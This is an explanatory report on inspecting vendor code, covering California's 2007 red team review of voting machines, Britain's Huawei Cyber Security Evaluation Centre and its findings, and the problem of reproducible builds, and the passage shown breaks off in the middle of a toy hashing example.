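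Part of the explanation is that some of the testing was thin, or at least that the reports didn't show how thorough it was. Two laboratories had tested Diebold's system. Wyle examined the hardware and its built-in software, and Hoke and Kettyle (2007), in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*, judged Wyle's work reasonably thorough. CIBER examined the rest of the software and the documentation, but wrote only 16 pages. None of CIBER's reports on the system explained its methods, tests or results in enough detail for a reader to judge how well Diebold met the standards.

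The laboratories also left some code out of their reviews. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006), in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, had reported a year earlier that the laboratories had not thoroughly reviewed the small programs, called scripts, that ran on Diebold's machines. Sequoia's system used six scripting languages. Normal certification did not cover its scripts, because people wrote them, or the system generated them, after the laboratory had finished. Some scripts could replace the voting machine's own software.

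The 2002 standards prohibited interpreted code except under special security provisions. The red team found a working script interpreter on Sequoia's touchscreen machines. Its commands could overwrite files and reset a counter that Sequoia's representatives had described as tamper-proof. The laboratory had either overlooked the interpreter or accepted it under the exception.

Even a careful laboratory might have missed many of the other flaws, because its task was to check the system against a list of requirements. An attacker looks for weaknesses that the list does not cover. California computer scientists made this point in a later statement, reproduced in The BRAD BLOG's *CA Computer Scientists Charge U.S. EAC Misused Security Findings*, arguing that the state had needed such drastic measures because conformance testing had not detected the flaws.

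The laboratories also tested the system under different conditions from those in the field. Diebold had given CIBER much stricter security policies than the ones in the manuals it supplied to counties. CIBER may therefore have approved the system assuming that counties would take precautions nobody had told them about.

The laboratories worked for the companies whose products they judged, which gave them little reason to look for problems. CIBER prepared its *Diebold Election Systems, Inc. Source Code Review and Functional Testing* (2006) for Diebold, and the report carried a notice that it contained Diebold's proprietary information. However, a commercial laboratory could find serious flaws when its client asked for them. atsec's *InkaVote Plus Source Code Review* (2007) notes that atsec was an accredited laboratory for Common Criteria certification. Unlike CIBER, atsec worked for the state,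 and it had a different task.

### The objection about safeguards

Vendors and county officials objected that the review was unrealistic. They argued that an attacker in a real polling place would have to get past locks, seals and poll workers, and then the post-election audit. Bishop (2007) acknowledged in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams had deliberately made no assumptions about such safeguards. The companies also complained that the examiners had code and manuals unavailable to the public, according to a news story reposted by Robalini (2007). Sequoia said nobody had ever successfully tampered with an electronic voting system in an actual election.

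The complaint about access was weak, at least for Sequoia, because the red team had not needed the source code. The threat model also reasonably included determined attackers who might get the code from an insider or a leak. Sequoia's point about past elections was not much stronger, because some of the attacks would leave little or no evidence. The lack of a known case therefore does not show that none occurred.

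The point about safeguards was more serious. Blaze and colleagues conceded that whether the flaws were practical threats depended heavily on each county's procedures, which they had not examined. But they argued that vendors and officials had designed many of these procedures assuming the software was much more secure than it was. A seal, for example, can at best reveal tampering, not prevent it. It is useless if officials keep using a machine after finding the seal broken, but if they always remove the machine, an attacker can shut down a polling place by breaking seals.

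The usual checks on the machines had similar gaps. California counties set aside a random sample of machines on election day and tested them, but this would not catch malicious software installed after the machines reached the polling places. Counties also recounted by hand the paper records from 1 percent of precincts, but this check would fail if the software printed a false record and the voter did not notice.

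The review established that the software could not protect an election by itself. It did not establish how likely an attack was to succeed in any particular county, and nobody had shown that the counties' procedures would stop one. An earlier study shows how much the verdict depends on assumptions about procedure. In 2006, the company Pacific Design Engineering examined Sequoia's system for Alameda County and found several of the same weaknesses, including the fixed keys. It still called the system "inherently secure" because it expected network security and human precautions to make up for the weaknesses.

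Some critics also questioned the reviewers' impartiality. McCormack said their backgrounds should be disclosed, and the association of county governments objected that some reviewers had already expressed strong opinions about voting technology. The state had posted the reviewers' biographies online. The published findings are a better answer to the charge of bias, because they were detailed enough for the vendors to dispute specific claims about their own code.

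### Too little time, and a weak penalty

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, thought the review was too easy on the vendors. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, he argued that a month was too little time for such work and that the vendors had been slow to supply what the teams needed. He quoted Bishop, who said some documents had arrived on July 13, too late for the red teams to use, and some helpful software had never arrived. Schneier thought it was only luck that the machines were bad enough for the reviewers to find flaws so quickly. Next time, a vendor might hold back its weakest code for a few weeks, and the state might then announce that the system had survived vigorous testing.

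Schneier also complained that refusing to cooperate had carried no penalty. That was true when he wrote it, but Bowen withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus the same day. He then acknowledged that she wanted to do the right thing, but still said she had no idea how to conduct a security review.

The later history of InkaVote Plus supports part of his criticism. The withdrawal applied to elections from February 5, 2008, but Bowen restored approval, with conditions, on January 2, so ES&S never missed a statewide primary or general election because of its refusal. ES&S eventually had to submit to the review, but the public hearing on its system came nearly four months after the hearing on its competitors' products.

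### What Bowen decided

Bowen announced her decisions just before midnight on August 3, minutes before the legal deadline. She withdrew approval of the Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems and immediately reapproved them under new conditions, which the New York Times' *California Restricts Voting Machines* (2007) described as strict.

EFF listed the main conditions for Diebold and Sequoia. On election day, each precinct could use only one touchscreen machine, to meet federal requirements on access for voters with disabilities. Officials had to count all the votes from these machines by hand, and the vendor had to pay for the extra auditing. Any machine that crashed had to be taken out of use. The state also banned wireless components and allowed members of the public to inspect the seals. Bowen set less strict audits for Hart's machines and did not limit how many each precinct could use, because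 she considered them less vulnerable in some ways.

Most of these conditions made elections less dependent on the software without requiring anyone to repair it. Before the primary, for example, counties had to reinstall all voting software from certified copies. This would remove anything an attacker had already planted, but the certified copies contained the same flaws. Officials also had to reset encryption keys before each election. This could do little to protect Sequoia's system, because the vendor had built nearly all the keys into the software.

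Repairing the software would have been slow. The reviewers who read the Sequoia and Diebold code both thought those systems needed a fundamental redesign, and Blaze wrote that all three systems did. Certification also made smaller repairs harder. Vigna and colleagues pointed out that changing a single built-in key would mean changing the software, so the vendor would have to get the system certified again.

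The flawed systems stayed in use under restrictions for years. The state revised its conditions for the Diebold system as late as December 2009 and withdrew the last approvals for the company's products in August 2019, according to the California Secretary of State.

### After the review

Ohio published a similar study, called EVEREST, in December 2007. Teams from universities and industry examined systems from Hart, Premier (the new name for Diebold's voting machine business) and ES&S. California's summer review had not covered ES&S's main products. EVEREST reached similar conclusions to California's review, according to the computer scientists' statement on The BRAD BLOG. This makes it harder to attribute California's findings to the choice of reviewers or to a single bad version of the software.

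Federal certifiers were slower to respond. The same statement criticised the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that had taken over certification, for approving a laboratory's test plan that gave too little weight to California's findings.

The limit of one touchscreen machine per precinct pushed the affected California counties back towards paper ballots and optical scanners. The state also began to use the review's methods on new products. According to the California Secretary of State's summary, in February 2008 the state published the results of a source code review and red team test of an ES&S system, and again kept the sensitive details in confidential reports. *Red Team Testing Report* (Stauffer, 2014) describes a later test of a system from Dominion, whose machines many California counties went on to buy. Los Angeles County replaced InkaVote Plus with a county-owned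 system.

California still requires source code review and attack testing before it approves a voting system, so counties no longer have to buy machines before learning about their flaws, as they did in 2007.

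## Who controlled the centre that inspected Huawei's code?

In Britain, Huawei's own employees inspected its code, whereas California's inspectors worked for the state. The Huawei employees needed security clearance from the British government to keep their jobs. Britain adopted this arrangement only after Huawei's equipment was already part of the national telephone network.

### Why Britain set up the centre

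In 2003, BT, which runs much of Britain's telecommunications infrastructure, invited bids for a £10 billion upgrade and told officials that Huawei was interested. The officials didn't tell ministers about the security concerns until January 2006, after BT had awarded Huawei a contract, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, said it was "shocked" by this.

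Under the Telecommunications Act 1984, the government could have barred BT from using Huawei, and could also have required access to software source code. Officials feared that blocking the contract would damage trade and diplomatic relations, and that BT might claim hundreds of millions of pounds in compensation. Britain later had to negotiate for the kind of access it might have required under the Act.

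BT began installing Huawei's equipment in January 2007 and managed the risk itself, with GCHQ's help. Intelligence officials had warned that an attack through the equipment "would be very difficult to detect or prevent". Other operators (companies that run telephone and broadband networks) then started buying from Huawei. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) explained that HCSEC was meant to extend BT's protections to these operators.

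The government proposed the centre to Huawei in February 2010, and it opened that November. Huawei had a commercial reason to agree, because it wanted other governments to trust it. The inspectors were to concentrate on updates to equipment already in use, where GCHQ's experts thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden.

The centre started slowly. Huawei's headquarters was reluctant to let all its code leave China. HCSEC needed both the code for individual products and the platform code beneath it, but it could not download any platform code until March 2012. Operators did not have to use the centre, and in 2013 only three of the five with Huawei equipment did.

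### The objection to Huawei's role

The committee had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. When the committee learned that Huawei also employed the staff, it objected that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to be seen to provide it. It recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead. If that proved impossible, it wanted GCHQ to audit the centre's work and the government to help select the staff.

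GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could achieve more than outsiders because they could use the company's internal defect-tracking system and had more influence over its engineers than a contractor would. GCHQ also checked the centre's findings with its own technical work. It assured the committee that the centre managed its technical staff entirely by itself, and that no Chinese national had a say in their pay, bonuses or promotion.

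The committee was not convinced. It pointed out that GCHQ had compared Huawei's employees with contractors, when the proposal was to use GCHQ's own staff. It also said that better engineering at Huawei would not protect Britain from deliberate flaws.

The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the centre and sided with GCHQ in December 2013. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) gives his reasons. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would make it harder to give outsiders full access to its products. The taxpayer might also become liable for losses if GCHQ put itself between Huawei and its British customers.

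These practical reasons for keeping the staff at Huawei did not remove the conflict of interest, which Darroch proposed to manage with closer supervision. GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff, whereas previously it could only block candidates by refusing them clearance. An Oversight Board would set the centre's objectives and commission a yearly audit of its independence.

### Who decided what

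The Oversight Board began work in early 2014. Its terms of reference, together with the Board's annual reports, show how Huawei and the government divided control of the centre:

| Matter | Huawei's part | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and money | Owned HCSEC and paid for it | Paid for the yearly audit |
| Choice of products | Supplied the code and equipment | NCSC approved the work programme |
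| Senior appointments | Had to agree to the choice; set the terms of employment | Chaired the selection panel; had to agree to the choice |
| Other staff | Employed them | Granted or refused security clearance |
| Oversight Board | Deputy chair and other seats | Chair, with the final say in a disagreement |
| Choice of auditor | Deputy chair had to agree | Chair had to agree |

The Board's deputy chair was Ryan Ding, an executive director on Huawei's main board. HCSEC's managing director, executives from BT and Vodafone, and officials from several government departments also had seats. The Board normally worked by consensus.

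The appointment of a new managing director in 2015 shows how Huawei and GCHQ shared control. Huawei wrote the job description and GCHQ agreed to it. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired the interview panel, which included Huawei's own security chief, a former British official. The panel chose David Pollington, who had spent twelve years at Microsoft, to replace a man who had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. Pollington then travelled to China, where Huawei ratified his appointment. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in its first report that the government thought the process took too long.

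Operators, the NCSC and HCSEC set priorities for inspection together, and an NCSC technical director signed off the programme. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. HCSEC could work for customers abroad only if Huawei and the British government both approved.

Neither HCSEC nor the Board could stop an operator from buying a product. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes an operator that deployed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation. A year later, the operator had still not upgraded to a version that HCSEC could evaluate.

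### Staff, clearance and budget

HCSEC's staff had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Vetting typically took six months. Until it was complete, new recruits worked under escort and had no access to sensitive data.

This requirement made it hard to recruit. Candidates had to be British nationals with scarce technical skills who were willing to work in Banbury. Some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. Three people HCSEC had already hired failed the vetting in 2017, and another failed in 2018. All four had to leave.

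The centre nonetheless grew from 18 staff in early 2012 to 25 in 2014 and 38 at the end of 2018. The number fell to 34 at one point in 2019 but was 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), the centre's budget for 2018 was 60 percent larger than for 2017, though part of the increase paid for a move to larger premises.

Even the larger team could not read all the code. GCHQ had told the committee in 2008 that telecommunications equipment contained over a million lines of code, and that nobody could be "absolutely confident you have found everything". HCSEC therefore built its own tools to scan products automatically and direct its analysts to the riskiest parts. Because the staff had to be selective, the NCSC's control over which products they inspected mattered more.

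### What the auditors tested

Each year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined whether HCSEC could work without undue influence from the rest of Huawei. It looked at the centre's budget, personnel, purchasing, planning and reporting, and at how well Huawei cooperated.

The Board told the auditors, Ernst & Young, not to judge the technical ability of the staff or the quality of their tests, which the NCSC reviewed separately. It also excluded access to the building and its computer systems from the audits, though government security teams had assessed the new premises as sufficiently secure.

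Ernst & Young's audit also did not cover whether the overall governance model was appropriate. This was a more serious omission, because the committee had objected to the model itself. A good audit result could show that HCSEC was following the 2010 arrangements, but not that Britain had been right to let Huawei employ the inspectors.

The first audit and the last four produced these findings:

| Year examined | Findings |
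|---|---|
| 2014 | Four staff working without full clearance; Huawei setting bonuses without HCSEC's review; undocumented approval of budgets |
| 2017 | Two minor findings and two advisory notes, all about record keeping |
| 2018 | Late deliveries from Huawei |
| 2019 | Late deliveries; three reports that reached Huawei before the NCSC or operators; an error in one employee's probation record |
| 2020 | Late deliveries; a lapsed letter of authority; three staff without full clearance; missing monthly progress reviews |

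Ernst & Young still concluded each time that the safeguards were working, and the Board considered the problems minor, but some of them deserve more attention.

GCHQ told the parliamentary committee in 2013 that the centre managed its technical staff entirely by itself, but the auditors found that Huawei UK's senior managers calculated the staff's bonuses. HCSEC's managers learned the amounts only after Huawei had issued them. The Board's remedy was to let HCSEC's managers review the final amounts in future. The audit did not find that Huawei had used bonuses to reward favourable reports, but calculating them gave the company a possible means of influence over the staff.

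The letter of authority gave HCSEC's managing director control over the centre's money, staff and purchasing. The letter for 2020 expired on December 20, and Huawei issued the next one late. The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the gap had not affected the centre's work, but HCSEC's independence still depended partly on Huawei renewing the letter.

Late deliveries were the most persistent problem. Huawei had agreed to deadlines for supplying the code and equipment that HCSEC requested, but the Board left the deadlines out of its first report because it considered them commercially sensitive. In 2019 Huawei was late with 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests, and one of the late software deliveries delayed a planned review. In 2020, during the pandemic, it was late with 6 of 9 hardware requests.

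The Board asked for better processes but accepted the 2020 delays because they had not disrupted the centre's work. Bowen had been much stricter in California, where she withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus because ES&S delivered too late for the review. Britain already had Huawei's equipment in its networks and wanted the company to keep cooperating, so it had less to gain from a confrontation over a late delivery.

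### Who learned of a flaw, and when

From 2012, HCSEC reported each flaw to three parties at the same time. The government's experts (GCHQ, and later the NCSC) assessed the risk to the country, the affected operators protected their networks, and Huawei's headquarters worked on a fix.

This rule limited the government as well as Huawei. An unrepaired flaw in equipment used around the world could help GCHQ gather intelligence. Under Microsoft's programme, British agencies could decide whether to report a flaw to the vendor. HCSEC normally reported flaws to Huawei at once, which made it harder for GCHQ to keep one for its own use.

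The one exception was that HCSEC could delay giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance while the NCSC and operators assessed and reduced the danger. This happened in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The Board did not identify the flaw or say how long the delay lasted.

The delay gave British operators time to act before anyone at Huawei, or anyone in China with access to Huawei's information, knew the details. It may also have made Huawei's customers in other countries wait longer for a fix.

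The three reports that reached Huawei early, also in 2019, were the opposite kind of failure. HCSEC had rated all the flaws in them low impact. It then changed its software so that staff could not generate a report for Huawei until they had created one for the NCSC and the operators.

### Was the centre independent?

The Oversight Board's reports are good evidence that Huawei could not simply suppress bad news. In 2018, the Board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei's equipment, because of shortcomings in how the company developed its software. It again gave only limited assurance in 2019 and 2020. Huawei's representatives on the Board agreed to all three reports, and the Board said it had not put any of its analysis in a confidential annex.

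The unanimity is less impressive than it appears, because GCHQ had the final say and Huawei could not have blocked a report by voting against it. Dissenting publicly might also have hurt Huawei's reputation more than agreeing. Still, Huawei kept paying for inspectors whose published conclusions gave customers reasons to avoid its products.

The NCSC argued that finding so many problems was a sign of "the model working properly". That is a fair reply to the charge that Huawei's employees would protect Huawei. However, the critical reports cover only the products that HCSEC examined, so they cannot show whether anyone had influenced the choice of products.

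The Board wrote in its 2021 report that, in 2020, a "contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to decide which products HCSEC analysed. It attributed this to uncertainty about a telecommunications security bill that Parliament had not yet passed. The Board did not name the parties to the contract or the products affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei was responsible or how much the NCSC was unable to examine. The Board said only that Huawei understood its objection.

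Ernst & Young did not include the contractual matter in its four findings for that year, and the Board still concluded that the arrangements for HCSEC's independence had worked "robustly and effectively". The contractual matter does not contradict that conclusion, because the audit assessed whether HCSEC's staff could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters. The staff could be free to report whatever they found and still be unable to examine a product that the NCSC wanted them to inspect.

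## What did the inspectors find in Huawei's products, and was it fixed?

HCSEC found serious flaws in Huawei's products year after year. By 2019 Huawei was fixing most of the flaws HCSEC reported, but the Oversight Board still did not see the broader engineering improvements that would have made new flaws less likely.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

Each year the HCSEC Oversight Board told the National Security Adviser how well Britain was controlling the risks from Huawei's equipment. For 2014, it concluded that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion for 2015 and, according to the UK Government, for 2016.

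The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* described Huawei's code as improving but still "below industry good practice". HCSEC had found some of the flaws with widely available scanning tools, which an attacker could also have used. Three of the problems it found in 2015 needed specific action in operators' working networks. The Board still thought that HCSEC was giving the government and the operators what they needed to manage the risks.

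The HCSEC Oversight Board changed its mind in 2018 and gave only "limited assurance", for two reasons. HCSEC could not show that the code it read was the code running in British networks. NCSC officials had also learned, on a visit to Huawei's headquarters in September 2017, that the company did not properly control some of the security-critical software it took from other suppliers. Support for some of this software would end in 2020, often before the Huawei products containing it reached the end of their lives.

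The phrase "limited assurance" described how much the HCSEC Oversight Board would vouch for. It did not mean that anyone had attacked the equipment or that it was about to fail. A year later, the Board explained that it could give even limited assurance only because HCSEC's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects. In an emergency, the NCSC could use that knowledge to tell Huawei how to repair equipment already in the country. It had no such knowledge of products that HCSEC had not examined, and it thought these were very likely to contain new problems. The Board was therefore more worried about Huawei's future products than about the equipment operators had already installed.

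The main change by 2018 was that the inspectors knew more about the problems and had waited longer for Huawei to solve them, so the lower verdict is not evidence that Huawei's code suddenly got worse. GCHQ had first demanded in 2010 that Huawei keep proper track of its code and tools. HCSEC described many of the same failings in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

### What HCSEC examined

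HCSEC carried out two kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, it tested one product on its own, largely with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, it recreated part of an operator's network and looked for ways to attack it. It completed five product evaluations in 2014 and ten in 2015, and many more in later years:

| Year examined | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | The Board's conclusion |
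|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance; no material progress by Huawei |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | Progress on specific problems; no overall improvement in quality |

The fall in 2020 was due to the pandemic, because staff could do the most sensitive work only inside HCSEC's secure building.

HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few especially badly written components, not to a decline in the quality of Huawei's products. The totals depend on the inspectors' skill and choice of products as well as on the quality of the code, so they are a poor measure of whether Huawei was improving.

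The inspectors found much the same kinds of flaw each year. These included memory errors in code that anyone on the public network could reach, bugs that let malformed messages crash equipment, weak cryptography, and default passwords. An attacker who knew of such a flaw and could reach the equipment might read users' traffic, change the equipment's settings, or stop part of a network from working. Most operators had designed their networks to make the equipment hard to reach. The HCSEC Oversight Board said in 2020 that, as far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited these flaws in Britain.

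The Board repeatedly called HCSEC's researchers "world-class". The Shape of Code's blog post *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) asked what they were world-class at, and repeated a rumour that good software engineers were hard to recruit. If the rumour was true, HCSEC probably missed flaws that better engineers would have found. That would not weaken the case against Huawei's code, and Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering.

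### Two versions of a base station

The most detailed public evidence comes from HCSEC's comparison of two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the radio equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. Huawei meant the later version to include its improvements to how it developed software, so the comparison tested whether they had worked.

The Board commissioned the comparison in June 2018, at a meeting in Shanghai. On the same visit, Huawei described to the NCSC how it managed the software components in its products. The NCSC then chose a component itself and had the company's development database searched for it with Huawei's engineers present. The search showed that Huawei let its developers use an unmanageable number of versions, including some with known vulnerabilities. The officials would not have learned this from the description alone.

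The component was OpenSSL, a free and widely used code library for encrypting connections. It often handles data from strangers, so developers need to install its security updates promptly, which is simple if a product contains one copy. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the earlier version of the base station software contained 70 full copies of four different OpenSSL versions and 304 partial copies. The rest of the code contained fragments from ten versions, along with OpenSSL files that Huawei had modified. To fix one flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's programmers might have had to find and correct hundreds of copies.

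The later version had only six full copies, of two OpenSSL versions, and 17 partial ones. This was a large improvement, but the fragments and modified files remained. The later version also appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. An attacker could have read about them without seeing Huawei's source code. The Board did not say whether an attacker could have reached all ten in a working base station.

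### Safe functions that were not safe

HCSEC also checked how the base station software copied data in memory. In C, the standard function memcpy copies as many bytes as the programmer specifies, without checking whether they fit in the destination. If they don't, the result is a buffer overflow, as in Diebold's voting machines. Safer versions of the function also take the size of the destination and won't copy more than it can hold.

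HCSEC counted the calls to safe and unsafe functions in the binary from one of the base station's circuit boards, which handled data from untrusted sources:

| Type of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a block of memory (memcpy) | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11 percent |
| Copying text (strcpy) | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22 percent |
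| Assembling formatted text (sprintf) | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9 percent |

These roughly 1,200 unsafe calls may not all have been vulnerabilities, because an unsafe call does no harm if the programmer has already made sure that the data will fit. But one oversight is enough to create a vulnerability, and Huawei's own coding rules, mandatory since 2013, were supposed to prevent this.

Some of Huawei's developers had also written definitions that turned safe functions back into unsafe ones. The Board printed this example:

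```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

Before it compiles a program, a C compiler replaces whatever matches the first expression with the second. Suppose a programmer has set aside 16 bytes of memory for a name, and the program receives a message of 200 bytes. The programmer uses the function that looks safe:

```
SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(name, 16, message, 200)
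```

The definition changes this to:

```
memcpy(name, message, 200)
```

Without the number 16, the program copies all 200 bytes and overwrites the 184 bytes of memory after the space for the name. Another definition in Huawei's code kept the safe function but gave it the length of the message as the size of the destination. The function then compared a number with itself, so the check always passed.

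An inspector who read only the line with the safe name would think the code was protected. HCSEC avoided this mistake by counting from the binary, where the replacement had already happened. The Board wrote that such definitions made an auditor's job "exceptionally hard", and that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". HCSEC also found that Huawei had inappropriately switched off warnings from automatic code-checking tools. None of this proves sabotage, because developers short of time might have done the same to get old code past their own company's checks.

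### The old operating system

Many Huawei products in Britain ran an old operating system from another supplier. A modern operating system normally gives each program its own area of memory and limits what the program can do. On the older system, all the programs on a circuit board shared memory and had the same privileges. An attacker who took over the program that read messages from the public could therefore take over everything else running on that copy of the operating system.

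The supplier's normal support would end in 2020. Huawei bought extended support, which would provide fixes for newly discovered flaws but could not change the basic design. American trade restrictions imposed in May 2019 probably made that support harder to get.

The alternatives had problems too. Huawei had its own Linux-based operating system with more modern protections. But programs written for shared memory might not work properly when Huawei moved them to a system that gave each program separate memory, and some circuit boards had too little memory or processing power to run the new system. In 2019, the NCSC also examined Huawei's plans for maintaining its operating system and found them unsustainable. The Board described the choice as "an extremely difficult position for operators".

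Replacement did not begin until 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards. They fixed a further 35 percent in 2020, and another 23 percent reached the end of their supported life that year, which left 25 percent to fix.

The HCSEC Oversight Board called the progress in 2020 "remarkable" because engineers often had to visit the equipment in person during a pandemic. It expected the work planned for 2021 to make the risk manageable. However, more than three years after the visit to Huawei's headquarters, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 52 percent of the circuit boards. The Board did not say how much of the 23 percent the operators had removed from their networks.

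### A repair that added a new problem

In 2019, HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-access products, which connect homes and businesses to broadband networks. The code that handled messages from users was very badly written, and the products ran an old operating system that made the flaws more dangerous. Operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks.

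The NCSC told Huawei to patch the flaws, rewrite the code that handled the messages, and redesign the product's security. Huawei delivered the patch on time. But in making it, the company added a command that switched off the product's additional layers of protection. The Board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness".

Huawei also updated much of the message-handling code in 2019, but the NCSC had required a full rewrite. Huawei rewrote some more of the code in 2020, and HCSEC then examined it again. By then, Huawei had fixed all the original vulnerabilities. It had promised to finish the redesign by June 2020, but the Board's account of that year does not say whether it did.

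### Repairs without reform

Huawei got better at repairing individual flaws. In 2018, newer versions of its products still contained some serious vulnerabilities found in earlier evaluations. In 2019, the company generally repaired what HCSEC reported, apart from the mistake in the fixed-access patch. In 2020, it repaired every reported vulnerability "in line with expectations".

Huawei could fix the flaws on HCSEC's list without fixing the same flaws elsewhere. Britain's four mobile operators used five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019, and HCSEC had to analyse each one. Huawei said they all came from a single global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this. The NCSC therefore could not rely on inspections in other countries, or assume that a repair made for Britain would reach customers there.

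The Board had asked Huawei for deeper changes. In September 2018, it requested a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. The document Huawei delivered in October was mostly a general security analysis, and described how the company's processes were meant to work rather than what HCSEC had found. Huawei got four more weeks, but its next presentation showed no substantive progress. A summary by the law firm Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the lack of progress since the previous report "perhaps most troubling".

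In July 2018, a Huawei spokesman said the company was "grateful for this feedback" and committed to addressing the issues (Jackson, 2018, *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei*). Later that year, Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming how it developed software. The Board welcomed the money but described it as no more than a "proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

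A year later, the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan or a reasonable breakdown of how Huawei would spend the $2 billion. Huawei's 5G products were slightly better than its 4G products, and the fixed-access product with the critical vulnerabilities had already gone through the transformation programme. The NCSC thought Huawei might be fixing particular faults in products sold to Britain without changing how it worked as a company.

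For 2020, the Board reported "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected. The evidence for that year was thinner, because HCSEC was working under pandemic restrictions and produced only one report specifically on software quality. The programme was due to run until 2023, and the NCSC's technical director had considered five years close to a best-case estimate. The Board's last published report came too early to show whether the programme succeeded.

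### Carelessness or state interference

The NCSC did "not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference", and the Board included this view in both its 2019 and 2020 reports. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and poor security habits, and pointed out that many kinds of attacker could exploit them.

The findings fit that explanation. Duplicate libraries and outdated tools create work for the company's own engineers, and a saboteur would gain little from leaving in flaws that were already public. But the NCSC was judging only the defects that HCSEC had found, so its judgement did not rule out undiscovered back doors in Huawei's products.

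In a statement responding to the Board's 2019 report, Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report showed that Huawei's equipment had no back doors (Huawei, 2019). The Board had not said this, and had reported that HCSEC could not be confident that the source code it examined was the code used in British networks.

### The missing comparison

No government has published a comparable inspection of code from Huawei's main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia. The Board's reports therefore show that Huawei fell short of good practice, but not that its products were less secure than the alternatives. In the same statement, Huawei quoted the head of the NCSC, who had called Britain's oversight of the company "arguably the toughest and most rigorous". If he was right, Huawei's competitors had faced less scrutiny, and some of their flaws may have gone unnoticed.

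California's reviewers could compare three vendors, but in Britain nobody could tell from HCSEC's findings which problems were specific to Huawei and which were common in the industry. The NCSC expected a new telecommunications security law to improve "the security of all vendor equipment", which suggests it saw room for improvement at other companies too.

Some of the criticism of Huawei would hold even if every competitor had the same faults. Huawei broke its own coding rules, shipped software with vulnerabilities that had been public for years, and added a way to disable security protections while repairing a security flaw.

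The comparison matters more to an operator deciding what to buy. HCSEC had documented the defects in Huawei's equipment in detail, while those in a rival's equipment were largely unknown. The rival's code might be much better, or it might only look better because nobody had published an inspection of it.

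## How can inspectors know that the code they read is the code that runs?

HCSEC's inspectors read source code in Banbury, but the equipment in British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. To show that the binaries came from the code they had read, the inspectors had to build each product themselves and check that the result matched what Huawei had shipped. They first tried this in 2011 and failed, and by 2020 they had succeeded for only eight product builds.

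Huawei's disorganization caused much of the delay, but the underlying problem is common. For most software, building the same source code twice produces different binaries unless the developers have worked to prevent it.

### Why two builds differ

The binary that a build produces can depend on more than the source code, including the computer's clock, the names of its folders, the version of the compiler and many other settings.

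Recorded dates and times cause the most trouble. In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, Levsen (2026) listed "timestamps" six times among the common reasons for mismatches, followed by folder names. *Nix* (2026) describes some less obvious causes. A build that divides its work among several processors may assemble the pieces in whatever order they finish. Some programming languages store data in a random order, and a faulty program may copy whatever was in an unused piece of memory.

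A newer compiler may also translate the same line into different instructions, and *No Snake Oil* (2026) lists changes in tools among the recurring causes of mismatches. Leftover files can cause mismatches too, because a build that collects every file in a folder will include anything an earlier build left there.

### Comparing fingerprints

Inspectors usually compare two large files by their hashes. A hash is a short value calculated from every byte of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and a good hashing method makes it practically impossible to find two different files that share one.

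Suppose the build puts the day of the month in front of the eight bytes of the PIN checker from earlier. A toy fingerprint starts at zero. For each byte, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the byte's value, and keeps the last four digits.

| Build | Bytes | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's build, on the 4th | 04 31 C0 39 F7 0F 94 C0 C3 | 4489 |
| Inspector's build, on the 5th | 05 31 C0 39 F7 0F 94 C0 C3 | 1930 |
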